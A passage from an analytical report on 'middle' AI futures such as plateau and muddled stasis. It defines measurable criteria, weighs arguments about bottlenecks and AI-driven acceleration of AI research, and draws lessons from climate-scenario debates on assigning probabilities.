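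The Government Office for Science separates capability from its effects more clearly. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six factors, and gives both Slow Burn and another scenario, Open Frontier, the lowest score for capability, so that score alone cannot distinguish them. In both, AI improves more slowly after 2028. In Slow Burn, this is because of limits on computing power, data and current designs. Organisations restrict what AI may do on its own, and job losses stay within certain roles. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of computing power. Businesses turn to cheap models that anyone can download, adoption is much wider than in Slow Burn, and harm is hard to contain with security measures.

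"Slow" is also relative. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030, and many office workers spend the day managing several AI agents. Even the lowest score for adoption means that individuals and businesses use AI regularly. But the economic gain is minimal, partly because a market correction in 2028 holds back growth for a time, and populist parties campaign against the technology.

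CFG's Plateau scenario assumes that capabilities hit a ceiling, AI agents fail at long tasks, adoption is gradual and funding dries up. Together these assumptions make a coherent story, but they define a category poorly because a reader cannot tell whether a future with the ceiling but plentiful funding would still count. The scenario also has two endings under the same name, though the ceiling holds in only one. Which ending occurs depends on a single huge training run in 2027. If the run fails, share prices crash and start-ups fold, but by 2029 AI is a cheap and ordinary tool. If it succeeds, the plateau ends, a rival soon offers a comparable model for free download, hackers remove its safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms retailers and local governments.

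Plateau has dates that readers can check. Özcan and colleagues wrote that money for very large data centres would become harder to find by early 2026. The Government Office for Science reported that capital spending by the largest technology firms had more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. That counts against the story's timing, but a plateau could still begin later for the same reasons.

Aaronson and Barak define AI-Fizzle as a future in which AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon and has a significant effect, but a smaller one than people currently expect. They suggest that politics might cause this, or that the cost of reliable AI might rise so steeply that people remain cheaper for most jobs. They do not develop the scenario far because they set out to describe extreme cases. They also write that regulation is not terribly important in this world, which is hard to reconcile with their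 suggestion that politics might create it.

In the medium future of Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues, AI never becomes as clever as about the cleverest 4 per cent of people. But developers largely solve its problems with reliability and long tasks, and by spring 2027 companies can buy AI workers that are good enough for most jobs. Hiring for new knowledge work falls by more than two-thirds by autumn 2026 and practically stops by the following summer. Someone who tracked only the intelligence of the best models would mistake this rapid transition for stagnation.

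An older scenario, "It's Complicated", comes closer to a muddle. It is one of three scenarios for 2050 in *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. It describes irregular adoption of new technology and high unemployment in countries whose governments failed to plan ahead. Its end date allows for decades of uneven change, whereas Plateau and the OECD and UK scenarios stop at 2029 or 2030, apart from a short outlook to 2040 in the UK set. But "irregular" adoption could describe almost any technology in almost any decade, so a planner would need to add numbers to recognise this future.

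### Why "today's capabilities" is a poor boundary

Several of these definitions depend on when they were written. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI in 2030 closely resembles the best systems of 2025. To quantify this for software tasks, Hobbs and colleagues doubled their starting figure of 137 minutes and gave the result as 4 hours. They used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, according to the Government Office for Science, METR's figure had reached 12 hours, three times the scenario's ceiling for 2030. At a doubling every seven months, the rise from 137 minutes should have taken about 17 months. Changes in METR's test may explain part of the jump, but probably not all of it.

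By that measure, the stall scenario became impossible for software almost as soon as the paper appeared, unless AI systems lost abilities they already had. But progress could still stop in 2027, and anyone living through that would call it a stall. The OECD's 4-hour ceiling excludes this case, so a planner who kept it would have to give a stall a weight of zero, however likely it was that progress would stop.

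The lowest capability score in the UK set still requires systems substantially better than those of 2026, so the set leaves no place for progress that stopped soon after publication. This may be a sound judgment about what is likely by 2030, but it makes the set unsuitable for weighing a true plateau. A definition based on expectations also shifts depending on who applies it. If AI ends up writing most software and doing little else, people who expected a better search engine would call it a triumph, and those who expected a cure for cancer a fizzle.

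A planner can avoid this drift by defining a stall by the rate of progress. For example, she might say that capability has stalled if METR's figure takes more than three years to double, whatever level it has reached. This works only while the test still contains tasks that the best systems fail. She can also compare AI with a steadier standard, such as the work of experienced professionals in a fixed year.

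### A working definition of muddled stasis

Muddled stasis needs the most careful definition of all the middle futures, because "uneven" and "partial" will fit nearly anything. The following version uses three measures, one each for capability, use and social effect. A future counts as muddled stasis if it has no rapid transition or collapse before the plan's end date and meets all three conditions for at least ten consecutive years:

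- Capability: AI matches experienced professionals in 20 to 80 per cent of a fixed panel of 40 occupations.
- Use: in 20 to 80 per cent of the economy's main sectors, most employees work for organisations that let AI complete at least one core process without a person checking each step.
- Effect: real labour income per adult of working age changes by between −1 and +3 per cent a year, averaged over five years.

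For the first measure, testers would give the newest AI systems a set of tasks each year. Graders would compare the results with work that professionals did without AI in the base year, without being told which work was AI's. AI would match an occupation if its work was at least as good on half the tasks. Hobbs and colleagues mention a similar test covering 44 occupations, in which graders rated the work of leading AI systems as equal to or better than professionals' work 47.6 per cent of the time. But that test used precisely specified digital tasks. With only such tasks, the measure could pass 80 per cent long before AI could do the jobs themselves, so the set should also include physical work, care and open-ended projects.

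The second measure is stricter than the usual survey question about whether a firm uses AI, because nearly every firm may answer yes while changing nothing important. Counting by sector also prevents a few large industries from obscuring what happens in the others.

Labour income means all wages plus the earnings of the self-employed, adjusted for inflation. It is a better measure here than output per head, because output might grow at an ordinary 2 per cent while AI took over much of the work and owners of capital took most of the gains. Labour income per adult would then fall, whereas in a boom that raised everyone's pay it would rise above the upper limit. Events unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis, also affect labour income, and the five-year average only partly corrects for this.

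Ten years is long enough to include at least two elections in most democracies and probably a rise and fall in investment. Without a minimum duration, any brief pause before a takeoff would count as muddled stasis. But nobody can confirm this scenario until it has lasted a decade. Until then, a planner can say only that events are consistent with it.

No study has calibrated these limits. They suit a rich country, and a country whose wages are catching up with those of richer neighbours might need a higher ceiling for income. The planner should fix the limits before she assigns weights. Otherwise she could make the scenario more probable just by widening them.

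A future that leaves these ranges is usually better described by another scenario. If AI matches professionals in more than 80 per cent of occupations while use stays in range, that scenario is slow diffusion. If use passes 80 per cent over several decades and incomes stay in range, society has absorbed the technology slowly, as it did electricity. A sharp move in labour income, up or down, is a reason to check whether a rapid transition or a collapse has begun.

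### Two borderline cases

The first case extends Slow Burn to 2040. The Government Office for Science suggests that, if the obstacles to adoption persist, AI's economic legacy could remain modest, like that of information technology in the 1990s. Suppose AI matches professionals in 12 of the 40 occupations (30 per cent) and labour income grows by 1 per cent a year, both of which are in range.

The result then depends on use. In Slow Burn, adoption is concentrated in finance, technology, professional services and the life sciences. National statistics usually divide an economy into about twenty sectors, including finance, information and communication, and professional services, while the life sciences are split between research and manufacturing. Even if organisations in all three sectors let AI work unsupervised, the share would be 15 per cent and the case would narrowly fail. The planner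 would classify it as strong effects in a few sectors. If public administration did the same, the share would reach 20 per cent and the case would pass.

A difference of one sector should not change anyone's preparations. The planner can test the 20 per cent limit by moving it to 10 and then to 30 per cent and seeing whether her conclusions change. If they do, she needs a better reason for choosing 20 than that it is a round number.

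The second case is summer 2027 in the story by Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues. AI does most knowledge work well but little physical work, so suppose it matches 20 of the 40 occupations and 8 of the 20 sectors have handed over a core process. Hiring for knowledge work has almost stopped, but most managers avoid mass layoffs for fear of bad publicity, so total pay has hardly fallen yet. All three measures are in range even though the transition is clearly rapid.

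The ten-year minimum prevents a false confirmation, but the income measure reacts slowly. If labour income had been growing by 1 per cent a year and then fell by 2 per cent a year, the five-year average would reach −0.8 per cent in the third year and cross the limit only in the fourth, at −1.4 per cent. By then, many graduates would have failed to find work. The planner can still use labour income to decide which scenario a decade belonged to, but she needs a faster measure for early warning, such as the number of new hires in the most exposed occupations.

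## Whether partial stagnation can last

A future counts as muddled stasis only once it has lasted ten years, so a planner who takes it seriously needs a reason to think change will stay slow and uneven for that long. Possible reasons are that research may get harder, money and electricity may run short, or organisations may need decades to adapt. But AI may speed up AI research, and several writers argue on broader grounds that no middle state can last.

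### Harder research and limited inputs

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the pace of progress in several industries with the number of researchers behind it. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, chip makers came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

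If AI research follows this pattern, steady progress requires ever-growing inputs, which it has had so far. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Combined, these gains multiply "effective compute" about 11-fold a year, or about 3.5 doublings.

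Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long, because five years of such growth would multiply it almost a hundred times. If it levelled off while the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings, so a shortage of money would slow AI down without stopping it.

The slowdown would be worse if better algorithms helped only on ever-larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula. In it, an AI system's capability equals the computing power used to train it times the quality of its algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level of the computing power. If computing power stays at 100, capability cannot exceed 10,000, however clever the algorithms become. Earlier research found faster algorithmic progress at large scale, but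 Cunningham and colleagues suggest this could instead be because developers were planning large training runs and looked for algorithms suited to them. If runs stopped growing, developers might look for different algorithms.

Opposition from residents also limits growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects stopped by local resistance in the first three months of 2026. Such obstacles tend to be temporary, since developers can build elsewhere and utilities can add power stations within several years. Falling research productivity isn't temporary in this way, so it is a better reason to expect stagnation over decades.

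### Organisations that change slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society even if its methods improve quickly. After researchers invent a method, firms have to turn it into products, people have to learn when to use them, and organisations have to change their structure and rules. Their historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced the steam engine with a large motor. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors.

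Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that writing took centuries to spread and printing took decades, and that institutions eventually absorbed both. But he also finds that people took up each wave of computing, from personal computers to AI, faster than the one before, so the history of writing and printing may overstate how long AI will take to spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so Genewein and colleagues read the word too narrowly when they take it to mean effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that a normal technology need not be trivial or predictable. They argue that AI will diffuse slowly, which is compatible with a very different economy by 2060.

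The main weakness of the argument is that AI companies use their own systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that developers can use an improved system for research almost immediately. According to figures they cite from the AI company Anthropic, the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent by May 2026, and slow adoption in hospitals and courts did not delay that rise.

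Slow adoption reduces revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues expect even minor obstacles to deployment to hold back purchases of more computing power. Slow diffusion could then prolong itself, because weak sales would reduce research, which would lead to fewer products worth buying. For now, research depends only loosely on sales, because AI companies pay for most of it with investors' money. It would depend more on sales if investors lost patience.

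### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Even within a laboratory, AI may speed up some tasks and not others. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them 100 times faster but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The 80 hours shrink to 0.8, so the project takes 20.8 hours and the whole becomes only about 4.8 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes

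1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

times faster. Making the AI faster still hardly helps, because even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the project would be only five times faster.

Extending AI to more of the work has a much larger effect. If AI does 95 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the whole becomes about 17 times faster, and at 99 per cent it becomes about 50 times faster. A bottleneck can therefore sustain a middle future only while part of the work cannot be automated.

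The formula also assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers may be able to work around a slow task, for example by running many cheap simulations instead of a few careful experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with a parameter, σ, for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can do a share *a* of research tasks and has unlimited computing power, research output can rise to at most

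(1 / (1 − a))^(1/(1−σ))

times what people alone would produce. With σ at 0, meaning no substitution, and AI doing 80 per cent of the tasks, the limit is again five times. With the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, it is about 62 times. The same stubborn 20 per cent could thus mean a modest speed-up or an enormous one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would hold up the rest.

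*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that participants in 11 interviews brought up limits on computing power. Both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to find it harder to choose good research ideas than to carry them out. Two participants thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

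Humans may not stay better than AI at this kind of judgment, which researchers call "taste". Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and one from April 2026 beat them 64 per cent of the time. The company was assessing its own product, and a single decision is much smaller than a research programme, but the result is a reason not to treat taste as a permanent bottleneck.

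### When AI speeds up AI research

A simple model shows what happens when a technology helps to improve itself. Let A be the level of the technology, and let it grow at a rate of cA^k, where c is a constant and k measures how strongly the present level affects further progress. If k is not 1, the time it takes to get from A to 2A is

A^(1−k) × (2^(1−k) − 1) / (c(1 − k)).

The next doubling starts from 2A instead of A, so it takes 2^(1−k) times as long. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes one year.

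| k | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 years | 6.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times | 4.7 years | 8 weeks |

With k at 1.3, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 5.3 years. No real technology can do that, so k would have to fall at some point, and the model cannot show how far the technology would advance before then.

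With k at 0.7, progress slows but does not stop. The technology still improves about a thousandfold in 30 years, with most of the doublings in the first half. The model leaves out yearly growth in money, staff and chips, which can keep AI improving fast even if k is below 1. A low k therefore does not guarantee a middle future, though it removes one of the main reasons to expect progress to speed up on its own.

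The exact value of k depends on the scale of measurement. Measuring the square root of A instead, for example, would give 1.6 rather than 1.3. But no such change of scale can move k from one side of 1 to the other, so most researchers consider only whether k is above or below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could accelerate without more staff or computing power. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much AI capability grows when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which makes the first quantity 1, and they estimate the third at about 6.5. The product then exceeds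 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and its models gained 16 points over roughly the same period, which works out to 9 per cent a point when compounded. The engineers would have needed to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that even fourfold is an exaggeration. This puts k below 1 for the recent past, although they think the gain per point is rising.

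The result depends heavily on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Published estimates vary widely, and one that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough for acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

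Tadepalli's results are just as finely balanced. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough and does the tasks it already handles with less and less computing power. He expresses each condition as a return that must be above 1. His best estimate is 3.45 for new tasks (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The lower return, r, decides the outcome, since his equations imply that k = 1 + β(r − 1), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At r = 1.07, k is barely above 1 unless β is large.

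When Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the runs. The share was zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. The 49 per cent figure is not a reliable weight for planners to give a rapid transition, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would make acceleration less likely, and holds the total supply of computing power fixed, although companies are still adding to it.

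Chan and colleagues are more confident that progress would accelerate, but only once AI has taken over all of AI research. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for that situation. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, so the two views are compatible. Some of Chan's co-authors work for companies that are trying to automate this research, which gives them inside knowledge and a stake in the answer.

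The largest gap in the evidence is whether experiments must grow in proportion to training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot set off an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, this obstacle largely disappears. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled. A large training run can also last three months or more, however fast the AI researchers think.

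Forecasters in a small survey thought a sharp acceleration in AI progress was unlikely in the next few years. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast for a two-year period before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the groups gave 20.5 and 18 per cent respectively. The experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The exact figures mean little because there were only 18 participants.

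The value of k may also change. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a process until another part holds it back. Suppose two steps each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress slows until AI can improve the other step. Someone watching during the spurt might mistake it for the start of a takeoff.

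Acceleration could also stay limited to fields where answers are easy to check, such as programming, where Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely to come first. AI research could therefore go through a self-sustaining acceleration while the wider economy remains in muddled stasis, at least for some years.

### Arguments that the middle must end

Karnofsky (2021) calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy kept growing by about 2 per cent a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large as today. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of the present one. He concludes that this rate of growth cannot last that long and must give way to explosive growth, stagnation or collapse.

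The calculation is hard to dispute, but it is evidence against steady growth and is compatible with stagnation. At 0.2 per cent growth a year, the economy would take more than 80,000 years to reach the same size. Karnofsky also points out that rapid growth is only a few centuries old, so people have little reason to regard it as normal. This is a good reason not to assume that the next century will resemble the last, though it doesn't show when a change would come.

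Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts the long-run possibilities into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and a "posthuman" condition, in which people or their successors have far greater abilities than today. He finds it implausible that technology will stay near its present level, because that would mean humanity had reached its final condition during a period of exceptionally fast change. He adds that the longer the period considered, the less likely humanity is to remain within the range of the present human condition. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, also doubt that civilisation can stay broadly as it is into the distant future, since a catastrophe or a technological transformation would probably come first.

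Part of this reasoning is that small risks add up over time. A state with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year will probably survive the next twenty years but almost certainly not the next thousand. Bostrom's appeal to present trends is weaker. Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They also note that Bostrom said the posthuman outcome depended on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible, and that he treated both as likely but not certain.

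The inventor Ray Kurzweil has an answer to Adams's mistake. According to Fisher and Severini, he accepts that every individual technology levels off but expects a new one to take over each time, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. For AI, this would mean that a plateau in current language models lasts only until someone finds a better design. Genewein and colleagues consider such breakthroughs close to impossible to predict, so the plateau could last two years or thirty.

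### Would AI stop at human level?

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one considers large groups of AI systems. A program as capable as one person can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in memory, and exist in millions of identical copies that share what they learn. Even if no single copy improved, the group might outperform any human organisation. They expect computing power and diminishing returns to limit AI, but see no particular reason for those limits to lie at human level.

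Genewein and colleagues also give two reasons why human level might matter after all. AI systems learn mostly from human writing, so they may be unable to form concepts that people have not already invented. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on science from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. Developers also need a way to judge the output of AI that knows more than they do, and further training may stall without one. Genewein and colleagues think that groups of systems might overcome the lack of new concepts, but they leave open how to judge superhuman work.

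Their argument is stronger against a stall exactly at human level than against a plateau in general. They accept that present methods could reach their natural limits by the end of the decade, possibly before AI reaches human level. Muddled stasis doesn't require progress to stall at an exact point, because it covers AI that matches professionals in anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of occupations. Within that range, AI would be far above human level at some work and well below it at the rest.

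Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Even if the best systems stopped improving tomorrow, firms could use today's abilities on a scale they cannot afford now. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization" and consider some degree of it highly plausible. A capability plateau could therefore bring a decade of upheaval, and society would stagnate only if slow organisations or persistent bottlenecks kept firms from using the cheap AI.

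### Vinge's plateau

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", a point after which machines more intelligent than people would make the future unpredictable. In 1983 he presented it as inevitable. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen?*, he explored how the future might unfold without one, although he still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome if no catastrophe came first.

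In Vernor Vinge's "age of failed dreams", programmers never learn to make software that uses the growing power of computers intelligently, and very large software projects keep failing. Buyers then have less reason to pay for faster machines, so hardware stops improving too. The plateau is stable because, without that demand, nobody pays for the research that might have ended it.

The trigger looks less plausible now that AI writes most of the code at some AI companies. The economic mechanism looks more plausible, because investment could still dry up in the same way if customers found that each new model did little more for them than the last.

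Vinge then considered what might follow over thousands of years. In one scenario, the world returns to nuclear confrontation and destroys itself. In another, it settles into a long golden age of slow improvement. In a third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Technological capability plateaus in all three, so a planner who expects a plateau still has to consider how society might collapse during it.

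### Decades and millennia

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because these writers are discussing different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor write about the coming decades, Karnofsky's calculation covers thousands of years, and Baum and colleagues look further ahead still. Someone could accept both that AI will take forty years to spread through the economy and that no civilisation will stagnate for ten thousand years. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year from now until 2045, its total size would increase by less than half, and it would still be far from any physical limit on growth.

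A middle future such as muddled stasis could end in a takeoff or a collapse, but it could also end undramatically, with the last reluctant industries adopting AI and incomes still growing at their usual pace. Long-run arguments show that muddled stasis will probably end at some point, but a department planning to 2045 needs to know whether it will end in the next two decades, and how.

Fisher and Severini go further and treat the whole dispute over whether AI will transform society as a philosophical one about history and technological change. That fits the arguments about millennia, but the disagreement about the next few decades is partly empirical. AI companies could measure, for example, whether experiments have to grow along with training runs.

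In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from two opposing groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

A planner working to 2045 therefore cannot dismiss muddled stasis just because it must end eventually. She would have a better reason if she expected AI to take over nearly all AI research within a few years, k to stay above 1 after that, and the gains to spread well beyond software. If she doubts any of these, she needs to expect a rapid transition by some other route, such as continued growth in investment, before she can leave muddled stasis out.

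## Whether to attach probabilities, and how to plan with or without them

A planner who accepts that muddled stasis could last until 2045 still has to decide whether to assign it a probability. Climate researchers have argued over the same choice for a quarter of a century, and their experience shows how readers use scenarios that have no probabilities attached.

### The dispute over the emissions scenarios

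The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presented 40 scenarios up to 2100 without assigning them probabilities. The IPCC said none was the most likely or the best guess. It recommended using scenarios for systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood, and held that nobody can quantify what a model leaves out through ignorance.

In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* that policymakers could not judge the danger of climate change without some idea of the odds, and that if experts refused to supply probabilities, people who knew less would supply their own. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that natural scientists can estimate probabilities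 from repeated measurements, but a century of politics, population growth and invention happens only once.

Their argument rules out probabilities as observed frequencies but not as degrees of belief. A government that pays for sea walls instead of hospitals has already acted on some belief about future sea levels. The IPCC remained divided, and its next major assessment reported, in a passage titled *Building Experience with Subjective Methods*, that some analysts wanted no numbers until they had empirical data because they thought science should rest on tests, not personal judgment.

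Schneider was soon proved right about the users. In the same year, climate modellers who needed a probability range for future warming noted that the IPCC had given its scenarios no likelihoods, and they treated 35 of them as equally likely. Weighting scenarios equally favours the families for which the writers happened to produce more of them. The IPCC's four families contained 17, 6, 9 and 8 scenarios. Weighting all 40 equally gives the smallest family 15 per cent of the total and the largest 42.5 per cent, while weighting the families equally gives each 25 per cent.

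Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked climate specialists to compare pairs of possible emission ranges and worked out each person's probabilities from the answers. The specialists differed widely, but they clearly judged some ranges more likely than others.

Detailed storylines make users' probability estimates worse. Readers can easily picture a story with named causes and a plausible order of events, so they tend to think it more probable than a bare outcome, although every added detail makes it less probable. Four such stories can also lead readers to overlook other routes to the same outcome. A reader who has studied a story in which AI stalls because investors panic in 2028 may forget that a war over chips or a run of failed research could also cause a stall. She will then overestimate the probability of that story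 and underestimate the overall probability of a stall.

### How an extreme pathway became "business as usual"

The next generation of climate scenarios included four pathways, each named after the extra heat that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. The highest was RCP8.5, named for 8.5 watts per square metre. Its designers placed it at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. But many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing new.

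Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this use in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They expected the policies of the time to lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. Studies that compared strict climate policy with RCP8.5 alone therefore exaggerated how much the policy would achieve, and they left out the intermediate future that the world seemed to be heading for.

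Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 per cent of the pathway, and thought it a good guide up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match relied on high estimates of land-use emissions, while fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway. The two sides were partly discussing different periods, and a close match up to 2020 is weak evidence about coal use in 2090. Extreme warming remains possible with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected or thawing soils release more carbon, so RCP8.5 can still serve as a stress test.

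The mislabelling began before RCP8.5. In *The worst-case scenario* (2009), Schneider recalled that the IPCC's writers had considered all their scenarios equally sound, yet he called the fossil-intensive one "business as usual". Even he, the best-known critic of missing probabilities, had presented an extreme scenario as a baseline.

The newest climate scenarios have a lower upper range of emissions. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate model experiments, judged emissions as high as those behind the old extreme to be implausible because of the falling costs of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their new high scenario goes only as far as they still consider plausible. Calling a future implausible is a judgment about its probability, so scenario designers are again using likelihood to choose scenarios,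 even when they don't attach a number to each one.

Whether a planner should leave out the highest-emissions scenarios depends partly on what she can influence. In *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review for the US government, Parson and colleagues (2007) give the example of a port manager, who has almost no effect on the climate. He may assume that visible damage will eventually push governments to cut emissions, and so leave the very highest paths out of his plans. Officials who decide whether to cut emissions cannot do this. They would contradict themselves if they left out the worst paths because they expected strict policy, and then concluded from the milder paths that strict policy was unnecessary.

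The same problem arises with AI. A school district may reasonably assume that national governments will slow down a dangerous takeoff, but a national regulator who assumes this can no longer use her scenarios to decide whether to intervene, because they already assume intervention. Before she counts stop-and-go regulation as a probable middle future, she also has to ask how much of that probability depends on her own decisions.

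### What the writers of AI scenarios recommend

The main official AI scenarios follow the IPCC's example and attach no probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues present their four classes for the OECD as an unweighted baseline for analysing AI's effects. The UK Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as out of scope. It asks departments to test their policies against each scenario by considering what that world would mean for their area and how the policy would have to change. The office leaves new UK government action out of the scenarios, which avoids the circularity that Parson and colleagues describe, at least for British policy.

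The Government Office for Science argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting data or calculating probabilities. That is too strong for scenarios ending in 2030, because data will resolve much of what is now uncertain, such as whether the tasks AI systems can handle keep getting longer. A better reason not to assign probabilities is that the office's five scenarios are not mutually exclusive. It expects the real future to contain elements of several and perhaps to move from one to another, so their probabilities could not meaningfully add up to 100 per cent.

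The UK document still contains judgments about likelihood. According to its key findings, AI systems will "likely" operate with more autonomy by 2030, and commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures". "In most futures" means in most of the scenarios, so the claim depends on which ones the office chose to write. For the original set, experts voted on a shortlist of 13 and picked the five they thought most diverse and informative, not the five most probable. A reader who weighted the current five scenarios equally would give slower AI progress a 40 per cent probability only because two of them assume it.

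Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to choose and structure scenarios, especially those for which nobody has prepared. They advise against building a plan around a single expected date for AGI. They also ask for conditional forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance does not help an official much unless she also knows how that chance would change if she invested more or signed a treaty.

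Sarma and colleagues then sort policies by how much they depend on the date of AGI. Technical staff, facilities for testing AI systems and forums for international coordination should be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, so a government can pay for them now. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if the date is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is far off. Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to state their assumptions about timing openly and to reconsider them as evidence arrives. They would tie security measures to what AI systems have been shown to do, and help for workers mostly to observed effects on employment. Support for research would continue regardless of the forecasts.

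Most of this advice is sensible, but it mainly protects a plan against getting the date wrong and does less to protect it against a capability plateau. A large testing centre for ever more powerful systems would lose some of its value if the systems stopped improving, whereas staff who understand ordinary AI products would stay useful. Sarma and colleagues also warn against comfortable futures. That warning should extend to dramatic futures, because a planner can find one comfortable if her department already has staff and a budget for it. Language models drafted most of the RAND text under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it, so its survey of opinions deserves a little more checking than usual.

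Governments also cannot avoid the problem by waiting for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### Starting from the policy

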